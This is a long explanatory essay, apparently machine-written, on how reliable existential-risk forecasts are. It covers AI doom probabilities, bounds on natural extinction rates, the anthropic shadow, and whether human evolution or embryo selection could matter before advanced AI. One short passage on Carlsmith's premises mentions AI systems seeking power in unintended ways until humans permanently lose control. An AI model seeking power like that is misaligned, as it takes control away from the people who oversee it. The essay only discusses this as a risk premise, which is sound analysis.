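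Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. A logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster infinitely for ruling out an event that then happens, so someone considering a wide range of estimates has a reason to report the high end. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out possible reasons for underestimation, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a sound political principle, but a list of errors in one direction cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

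In 2024 they wrote that anyone who gave the XPT figures some weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because research had found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. That argument is now weaker, because on the questions that have since resolved, the two groups did about equally well overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

They republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they call the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They accept that numbers usually improve forecasts, and Narayanan advises LEAP. They object specifically to numbers for existential risk from AI, which policymakers may mistake for the output of a tested model. This is a strong objection to treating 5% or 10% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to think the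 true risk is small.

### Can anyone disprove a prediction of extinction?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told CNN, in an article republished by Scripps News, that scientific claims must be open to disproof, which separates them from religious arguments. The article compares warnings about AI with Elon Musk's statement that SpaceX aims to put people on Mars in five to seven years. Outsiders can check whether SpaceX has a suitable vehicle or lander, but the AI warnings include few steps they could check. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at RAND, calls such forecasts "prophecies" in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He thinks they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

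In its strictest form, this standard would rule out most statements about risk. A single day's weather can't disprove a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. Meteorologists test such forecasts by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days with that forecast. Nobody can test estimates of extinction risk this way, but that applies equally to a sceptic's estimate of 0.01%.

The demand is more reasonable as a request for detail. Nate Soares thinks the details don't matter, because an AI able to improve itself would find methods that people cannot imagine. This kind of reasoning can work when there is a track record. A beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play, because people have played many games against such programs. Superintelligent AI has no record. Soares's answer also means that no practical obstacle, such as the difficulty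 of making a deadly virus, could count against the prediction. Eric Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor, accepts such arguments in conversation or debate but wants measurable evidence before anyone bases legislation on them.

Events could prove some of the warnings wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo will be wrong about an intelligence explosion in 2027 if none happens that year. The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will be wrong if a company builds superhuman AI with present methods and humanity lives with it for decades. But Jacob Coxon's report that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade will not be proven wrong if everyone survives.

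### Would words be better than numbers?

Defenders of probabilities argue that words such as "could" are the main obstacle to holding forecasters accountable. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found many expert forecasts too vague to check. For example, an economist might warn that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis without defining a crisis or giving a deadline. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that numerical forecasts show who is consistently right about AI progress.

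Numerical forecasts can reveal disagreements that vague wording hides. In the 2023 debate, sceptics and worried experts could have agreed that AI poses "some risk", but their estimates differed by a factor of 170. This benefit disappears when people leave out the event or the date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists p(doom) figures of 99.99% from the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", which may be much broader than extinction, and none of the three has a deadline.

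Readers also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite her example, think an optimist's figure would have to be about a thousand times lower.

### Do decisions need a probability anyway?

Another reply is that nobody can avoid forecasting because, as Telling the Future puts it, every decision contains an implicit forecast. A government that takes no precautions against AI is acting as if the risk were too small to justify them, even if nobody has estimated that risk.

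The point is correct, but a decision usually implies only that the risk is above or below some threshold. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, someone who estimates 1% and someone who estimates 20% can both support it. A risk researcher commenting on the blog of the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests working out such thresholds first, because p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions. Lohn (2026) accepts in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can express their uncertainty in ways other than a single probability.

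A decision-maker also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Researchers can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, and then how much deflecting one would reduce it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. That makes it unclear what "no precautions" would mean. Forecasters can still compare two specific policies, though these conditional questions are harder.

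Unreliable estimates do not automatically favour doing less. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their blog, AI Snake Oil, asks in a comment how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. The criticism is fair, because their claim about restrictions needs its own evidence.

### Testing smaller predictions

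Forecasters can test parts of the argument before any catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worth making if the milestones are clear and matter outside the test. Their example of a poor milestone comes from a Metaculus question that defines human-machine parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. In 2024, forecasters gave this a 96% chance of happening before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought the definition was too weak to be useful for policy.

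Smaller disasters can help test forecasts of existential catastrophe because they are similar events. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. These range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. The forecasts give the largest disaster a probability of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If the smaller disasters happen much more often than predicted, that would be a reason to distrust the low probabilities for larger ones.

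Inferring the risk of large disasters from small ones is less reliable for AI than for asteroids, where the same physics applies at every size. A fraud or a hospital software failure might kill people or cost billions without showing whether an AI system could take control from humanity. It is also unclear how well the AI forecasters do beyond ordinary questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions.

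Such tests can check only some of Joseph Carlsmith's six premises. Researchers can observe whether companies build systems that plan and outperform experts, and whether some of those systems seek power in unintended ways. But by the time they could observe whether a failure would grow until humans permanently lost control, it would be too late to use the answer. The sceptics' own predictions in the 2023 study also suggest that evidence on the earlier premises may change people's views only a little.

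## How does the risk compare with natural extinction rates?

*Homo sapiens* has survived asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and diseases for at least 200,000 years, a much longer record than we have for new technologies. This record limits how high the natural extinction risk can plausibly be, and that limit can be compared with estimates of 1% or 10% per century.

### The bound from survival time

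If the annual risk of natural extinction is m and stays the same, the chance of surviving for T years is about e^(−mT). In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord considers a hypothetical risk of 1% per century. At that risk, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving the roughly 2,000 centuries it has existed. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly well below 1% per century.

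Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, compare possible values of m with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly survive for 200,000 years. At an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long is:

e^(−200,000/87,000) = e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.1

Humanity's survival to date is about ten times less likely at an annual extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 than at a very low risk, and about a million times less likely at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that an annual risk above 1 in 87,000 is unlikely and one above 1 in 14,000 is almost ruled out.

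The odds that the risk is below these values depend on a person's prior as well as on the factors of ten and a million. But only an extraordinarily strong prior would outweigh a factor of a million.

The bounds become stricter if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Higher annual risk is unlikely | Higher annual risk is almost excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
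| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is less relevant to a single species, because the genus survived while several of its species died out.

If the risk varied over time, the bounds apply to its average. They hold today only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Most natural risks have probably fallen, since people lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years but now live on many continents and grow many different crops.

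### How long do other species last?

If the annual risk of extinction is constant, a species' average lifespan is one divided by that risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil studies of mammals that found 0.4 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which implies average lifespans of about 560,000 to 2.5 million years. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate for vertebrates of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which implies an average lifespan of 500,000 years.

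Humanity's closest extinct relatives lasted about as long. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* for about 700,000. The median lifespan for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The corrected median corresponds to an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

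All these rates are well below 1 in 87,000, which supports the bound based on humans' 200,000 years of survival. The strictest bound, 1 in 870,000, is less secure because the highest mammal rate is 1 in 560,000. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and eat many kinds of food, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk. Modern humans probably drove some other hominins to extinction, so the hominin figures may overstate the natural risk.

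### How often do impacts and eruptions happen?

Geologists and astronomers have estimated how often particular natural disasters occur. The table gives the average intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, along with the equivalent chances per century.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
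| Impact of an asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption (over 1,000 km³ of material) | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, depending on the study | 1 in 170 or 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt (lava covering a vast area) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova (exploding star) | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst (intense beam of radiation from space) | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

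Only the higher estimate for supervolcanoes exceeds 1 in 87,000 a year. If that estimate is right, humanity has lived through about 12 such eruptions, so most of them cannot be fatal to the species. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba about 74,000 years ago, may have reduced the human population sharply, but this is controversial. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

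Asteroids 1 km across are also unlikely to kill everyone. Even if every 5 km asteroid, flood basalt, dangerous supernova and dangerous gamma-ray burst caused human extinction, the combined annual risk would be about 1 in 4.7 million, less than a fifth of the strictest bound. Mass extinctions are rarer still, with 18 in the fossil record over 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

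Ord puts the chance of an asteroid at least 10 km across hitting the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million. He puts the risk for this century at no more than a hundredth of that, because astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Comets are harder to detect in time.

### How much larger are the claimed human-made risks?

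Annual risks of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 add up to about 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.011% over a century. The next table divides three estimates of total risk by these bounds. The XPT figures are for extinction by 2100, converted to a full century by assuming a constant rate.

| Estimate | Risk per century | Multiple of the 1 in 14,000 bound | Multiple of the 1 in 87,000 bound | Multiple of the 1 in 870,000 bound |
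|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 16.7% | 23 | 145 | 1,450 |
| XPT experts | 7.6% | 11 | 66 | 660 |
| XPT superforecasters | 1.3% | 1.8 | 11 | 110 |

The totals include natural risks, but Ord and the superforecasters both consider these a very small part. Ord's multiples are somewhat too high for a comparison with extinction, because he also counts permanent catastrophes that leave survivors. But the bounds are upper limits, so the real natural risk may be much lower. Ord estimates natural risks, excluding pandemics, at 1 in 10,000 per century, and his total is about 1,700 times higher.

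These multiples show how unusual the present century would be if the estimates were right, but they are not evidence for them. James Fodor's much lower figures for AI and engineered pandemics add up to about 0.05% per century, less than half of what an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 would give. Someone who accepted his figures could not tell from the 1-in-87,000 bound whether human-made risks exceed natural ones, though the measured rates of impacts and eruptions would still suggest that they do.

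Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger, and give the Cuban missile crisis as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at between one-third and one-half. If one in a thousand such wars led to extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 bound. But 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption. Averaged over the 81 years since 1945, a 1 in 3,000 risk in a single year comes to about 1 in 240,000 a year, below the 1 in 87,000 bound.

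### The anthropic shadow

Nobody could discover that their own species had already died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record therefore makes the world look safer than it is. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that nobody could have lived to observe.

In their example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption and 50 of those would keep their inhabitants. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the past, only 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their record. Observers who took 1 in 11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving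 planets with a catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If Q is zero, no one survives to find such a catastrophe in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues therefore place no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They think the shadow affects estimates for asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares when researchers rely mainly on traces left on Earth.

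Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could change their bounds. They assumed that people must pass a further step, such as inventing writing or science, before they can study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens to about 1 in 53,000 at most, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The effect is small because a high risk of extinction leaves little time to reach that step. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would not find a 200,000-year record of survival.

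The bounds fail if science always takes almost 200,000 years to develop, because every scientist would then see a long record of human survival, whatever the extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Science could therefore probably have developed faster.

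Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence does not depend on it. She could treat a long period without a fatal eruption as ordinary evidence that such eruptions are rare. A human scientist has the same geological evidence, so Thomas thinks the human should reach the same conclusion, even though no human could have observed a history that included a fatal eruption.

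In his view, the factor of 5.5 leaves out the evidence that survival provides about how dangerous a planet is. Suppose that half of all planets are dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and the other half are safer, with a 1 in 11 chance. Life again survives 10% of eruptions. It lasts ten periods on only 0.25% of the dangerous planets, compared with 43% of the safer ones. A scientist who finds one eruption in the last ten periods should put the odds that the planet is one of the safer ones at about 39 to 1, the same as if eruptions never killed anyone.

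A scientist who takes survival as given, and so doesn't count it as evidence about the danger, gets a very different answer. Among planets that still have inhabitants, 39% of the dangerous ones and 9% of the safer ones have exactly one eruption in their record, so a record of one eruption favours the dangerous kind by about 4 to 1. The dispute is therefore about whether someone may count their own species' survival as evidence.

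Thomas's comparison with the Martian is a strong reason to count it, but the comparison depends on contested rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) are still trying to settle those rules in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, and Ord concedes in the interview that some theories would cause problems for his argument. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves at least millions of years.

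### Testing the shadow with the Earth's age

The lifespans of other mammal species help to check for the anthropic shadow, because human scientists could exist whether or not some other species died out. But these lifespans cannot rule out frequent events that destroy all life on a planet, since no scientist would be left after one. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence that would avoid this problem.

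The other planets in the solar system are intact, which is evidence against many exotic disasters. This evidence doesn't apply to vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere.

For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted long enough for a planet to form so late, and most observers would live on older planets. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. A short τ would make the Earth's late formation very surprising, so they ruled out values below 2.5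 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. One catastrophe every 1.1 billion years on average would mean a risk of about 1 in 11 million per century.

The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the method fails for most catastrophes. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed. If the danger begins when a planet forms and stays the same every year after that, young and old planets have the same chance of lasting another 4.6 billion years, so the date of formation carries no information about the danger. Kent's objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planet formed there.

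Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom's bound is too weak. If survival counts as evidence, they could use the 13.7 billion years that our part of the universe has gone without vacuum decay. By the same 95% standard, that rules out an average interval between decays of less than about 4.5 billion years. On either calculation, vacuum decay adds almost nothing to the natural risk.

### Why the record does not cover new technologies

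These bounds don't apply to dangers that did not exist for most of the 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural risks gives one of about 1 in 35 a year for nuclear extinction, which would allow a 94% risk over a century. There is no record for AI systems that surpass people in almost every field.

Survival since 1945 is also weak evidence about the total risk. It favours a constant risk of 1% per century over one of 1 in 6 by a factor of only about 1.15. Because human-made risks lack a long record, people have to judge them by other evidence, but Ord stresses that this lack does not make the risks high.

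Other vertebrate species have also survived for a long time, but that has not protected them from changes caused by people. *Vertebrates on the brink* calculates that if all the species now close to extinction die out by 2050, 1,058 will have disappeared since 1900, which is 117 times the nine expected at the background rate.

The historical record is still partly useful for estimating the extinction risk from natural diseases, although modern travel and medicine have changed the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts this risk above 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as high, or 870 times on the strictest bound.

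A long record is also useful when a new technology repeats something that already happens in nature. Some physicists have worried that particle accelerators could trigger vacuum decay or create matter that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and Tegmark and Bostrom assume that these are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to start such a disaster. Combined with their limit of one catastrophe per billion years, this gives an annual risk from accelerators of at most 1 in a trillion. Kent objects that under more cautious assumptions the natural collisions may be only ten times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster. He also disputes that 1 in a trillion is reassuringly small, because the disaster would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

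## Can human evolution or genetic enhancement matter within decades?

Humans are still evolving. Some writers have feared that evolution is slowly eroding the abilities a technological society depends on, and others have hoped that genetic technology could improve them. Either change would take effect only through new generations, so its importance depends on what else happens in the meantime.

### Bostrom's timing argument

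In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed a genetic decline in ability as a possible cause of a "crunch", his term for a future in which humanity survives but never develops much further. He called such trends "dysgenic", a word from the eugenics movement. He suggested that an advanced civilisation may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with more intellectual achievement were having fewer children. If this continued long enough, the species might become more fertile and less intelligent.

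Bostrom gave three reasons not to worry much. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although researchers had not settled whether important abilities had risen with them. He also expected genetic engineering to soon let parents choose genes associated with ability and health. His main reason was that natural evolution is too slow to have any significant effect before other developments make the issue irrelevant.

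In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed exactly as they are, he thinks, humans would probably evolve a stronger desire for children or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Bostrom (2009) adds that human evolution is probably unusually fast at present because people's surroundings have changed so much. But a newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, which limits how fast humans can evolve.

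Digital minds would not have that limit. Bostrom's 2004 paper is mostly about uploads, which are computer emulations of particular human brains. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the number of uploads might double within days. Competition between them could then favour minds that do nothing but work, or that have no conscious experience. In this scenario evolution becomes dangerous quickly, but only after uploading is possible.

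The argument about natural evolution depends on technology continuing to advance quickly enough to overtake a process that takes centuries. Bostrom said in 2002 that crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave no figures for how fast human abilities might change.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of selection with a simple formula:

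response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per child, and the average for their whole generation. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The response is the change in the next generation's average. It is smaller than the selection differential because the parents differ from their generation partly because of upbringing and circumstances, which genes do not transmit.

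Suppose an ability follows a bell curve and has a heritability of 0.5. People in the lower half have 2.25 children on average, and people in the upper half have 1.75. Weighted by number of children, the parents' average is then about 0.1 standard deviations below that of their generation. The next generation's average falls by 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05 standard deviations. Over three generations, or about 85 years, it falls by 0.15 standard deviations, which is a little over two points on an IQ test.

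The formula requires a selection differential that reflects genes, and family size by level of education is a poor substitute. In Iceland, men with a stronger genetic tendency towards education had fewer children, even though men with more education had slightly more when researchers controlled for their genes.

### Measured selection in Iceland

That finding comes from Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*. They used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of very many genetic variants. The score predicted 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' education. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, mainly because they started having children later. Men whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.054 fewer.

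The women had 2.84 children on average, and each parent passes on half of their genes. The mothers' contribution to the change per generation is therefore:

−0.084 / (2 × 2.84) ≈ −0.015 standard deviations

This is about −0.005 per decade, given an average age at childbirth of 27.5. Adding the fathers' contribution gives −0.009, and also accounting for the fact that people with high scores tend to have children later gives −0.010.

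Kong and colleagues checked this against the scores of people born in different years. Among those born from 1940 onwards, the average fell by 0.012 per decade, which is consistent with the calculation. Including older people exaggerates the fall, because people with low scores tend to die younger and more of them were already missing from the oldest cohorts when the researchers collected the samples.

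The next table converts these trends into IQ points. In a sample of 1,577 Icelanders, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an IQ 3.8 points higher. The score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on education, so Kong and colleagues also made an estimate for the full genetic influence. They assumed that genes account for 30% of the differences in education and that the unmeasured part of the genetic influence behaves like the measured part.

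| Trend | IQ points per decade | Change over 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical case above | −0.27 | −2.3 |
| Iceland, measured score only | −0.038 | −0.3 |
| Iceland, extrapolated to the full genetic influence | −0.30 | −2.6 |
| Rise in test scores, 1932–1978 | +3.0 | – |

The rise in test scores, known as the Flynn effect, was ten times as fast as even the extrapolated decline. Many researchers attribute the rise to changes in society and technology, since genes cannot change that quickly. A fall of 15 points would take 500 years at the extrapolated rate and about 4,000 years at the measured rate.

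The Icelandic figures are best treated as rough, because part of what a genetic score for education predicts seems to come from the family a child grows up in. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* examined 1,095 sets of parents and children and found that the link between a child's score and achievement at age 16 shrank by 34% after accounting for the parents' scores. If the same reduction applied to IQ in Iceland, the measured decline would be about 0.025 points per decade.

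The direction of selection also varies. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* finds a long-term increase in the genetic predictor of schooling, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. Nobody went to school for most of that period, so selection must have acted on something else. These variants overlap, for example, with ones that lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that selection on education ran in opposite directions for men and women, and cites similar results from the Nordic countries.

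British data suggest changes about the same size as Iceland's. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* calculated scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people of European descent. Several of the scores changed by about 0.05 standard deviations over 30 years, or 0.017 per decade, though emigration and differences in who volunteered could have contributed.

So natural selection on these traits is measurable, but a change of two or three IQ points by the early twenty-second century is close to the largest the evidence supports. Worries about such a decline also have a poor record. Kong and colleagues note that people in Britain were already worried about it more than eighty years earlier, and test scores then rose for decades.

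### How much can parents gain by choosing embryos?

Embryo selection can change a trait much faster than differences in family size. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, calculates a polygenic score, and transfers the embryo with the highest score first. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly:

gain = k × √(r²/2) × 15

Here r² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. It is halved because siblings vary genetically only about half as much as the population. k is the expected gap between the best embryo and the average one, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

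Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that genetic differences between a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the clinic can predict them fully. The best of ten embryos would be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the couple's average, which gives the 11.5 points. Real genetic scores predict much less of these differences, so the actual gain would be smaller.

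| Estimate | What the clinic can predict | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, best of ten | All genetic differences between the embryos | 11.5 |
| Gwern, upper limit, best of ten | Everything that common variants could reveal | 9 |
| Gwern, best of ten | What the best score of 2016 revealed | About 3 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | What the scores of the time revealed | About 2.5 |
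| Gwern, after losses during IVF | What the best score of 2016 revealed | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The independent writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, gets the lowest figures from two groups of real IVF patients. A typical patient has about five embryos, not ten. Some embryos have abnormalities or do not survive freezing, and others fail to implant or end in miscarriage, so parents often don't get a child from the embryo with the highest score.

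Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, also stressed how uncertain the result is for any one family. They compared the genetic scores for height of grown-up children in large families with the children's actual heights. In most of the families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest. Height is easier to predict from genes than IQ, so parents choosing for intelligence can expect to be disappointed more often.

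The effect on a whole population would be smaller still. Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose. If 10% of children gained three IQ points, the average would rise by 0.3 points, about as much as the Flynn effect added in one year.

However, averages may be the wrong measure if scientific progress depends on a small number of exceptionally able people. About 0.13% of a population scores at least three standard deviations above average. If 10% of children, otherwise typical, gained 11.5 points, that share would grow by about 85%. A three-point gain would increase it by only 9%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. This is reasonable if genetic prediction becomes very good, but "significant" seems too strong for selection using the genetic scores that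 clinics have had so far.

### Screening and editing in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, US companies including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight have offered to rank parents' embryos by predicted intelligence as well as disease risk. The medical evidence is much weaker than the marketing suggests. A 2025 review, *Foretelling the Future*, describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, not from children born after screening.

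Most research has been on screening for disease, which is less controversial, and even there the benefits look modest. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) showed in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* that how much screening helps depends on how parents use the scores. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) concluded in *What's the use?*, a commentary on that paper, that screening against traits influenced by many genes would have few benefits.

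More recently, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing embryos by genetic score for breast cancer with choosing them by the usual grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. The study advises against using polygenic screening on its own as a routine method.

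Gene editing could in theory achieve more, because it doesn't depend on which embryos a couple has. The first children from edited embryos were born in China in 2018 and 2019, after the scientist He Jiankui altered a single gene to try to protect them from HIV. But intelligence and education involve thousands of genetic variants. The strongest one in the Icelandic study explained 0.1% of the differences in education. If half of all copies of the gene carry that variant, adding one copy would increase education by about 0.045 standard deviations, or two months of schooling.

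Gene editing would therefore need to change many variants safely. Scientists would also need to know which variants cause the difference, since a polygenic score works just as well with variants that merely sit near the causal ones. Gwern's review, based on the methods of 2016 and 2017, found that editing could make only a few changes at a time and that each one risked damaging other parts of the genome.

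Iterated embryo selection could have the largest effect of any proposal. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat this many times in the laboratory before anyone became pregnant. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations, and that the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Gwern thinks the technique could be decades away and may never reach clinics. He compares it with human cloning, which people expected long ago but which has never happened, as far as anyone knows.

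### From birth to working life

Even a perfect method of enhancing embryos would take at least 20 years to produce working adults. A child conceived with embryo selection in late 2026 would be born in 2027, turn 22 in 2049 and, after a doctorate, could become a researcher at 27 in 2054. If iterated embryo selection became available in 2040, the first researchers born through it would start work in about 2068.

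Most current forecasts put human-level AI between 2027 and 2050. If they are right, Bostrom's argument holds easily, because genetic enhancement would come too late to influence how people build the AI, and natural selection would have had less than one generation to act.

The forecasts are far from certain, though. The LEAP experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Without that assumption, their figures imply a 60% chance that AGI will not exist by 2050 and a 40% chance that it will not exist by 2065. The full forecast therefore gives genetic enhancement a fair chance of having some effect, even though the median year alone may make it seem irrelevant.

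If human-level AI arrived in 2080 instead, natural selection would still matter little. At the extrapolated Icelandic rate, average IQ would be about 1.6 points lower by then, and better schooling or nutrition could easily outweigh that. Embryo selection could have affected two generations by then. People conceived through iterated selection could be working in science by the 2060s or 2070s, if the technique works at all. They might speed up research on dangerous technology as much as research on safety, so it isn't clear that enhancement would reduce existential risk.

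If AI arrives late, the importance of human genetic change depends on the cause of the delay. If AI proves difficult while biology continues to advance, deliberate genetic change will overtake natural selection, as Bostrom expected. If a war or a collapse holds back all technology for centuries, there may be neither AI nor embryo selection, and natural selection becomes relevant again. But it might not continue in its present direction. Kong and colleagues think the Icelandic trend depends on the social environment, and a collapse would change who has children and when.

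### Biology as a yardstick for AI

Researchers also use evolution and the human brain to estimate how much computation intelligence requires. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that used several such estimates, which she called biological anchors, to forecast when transformative AI would become affordable.

The lifetime anchor is the lowest and treats growing up as the brain's training. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person learns for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor is the highest, at about 10^41 operations, and counts the activity of all nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor about 5% of the weight and the evolution anchor about 10%. She relied more on estimates of how large a neural network would need to be and how much training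 it would take.

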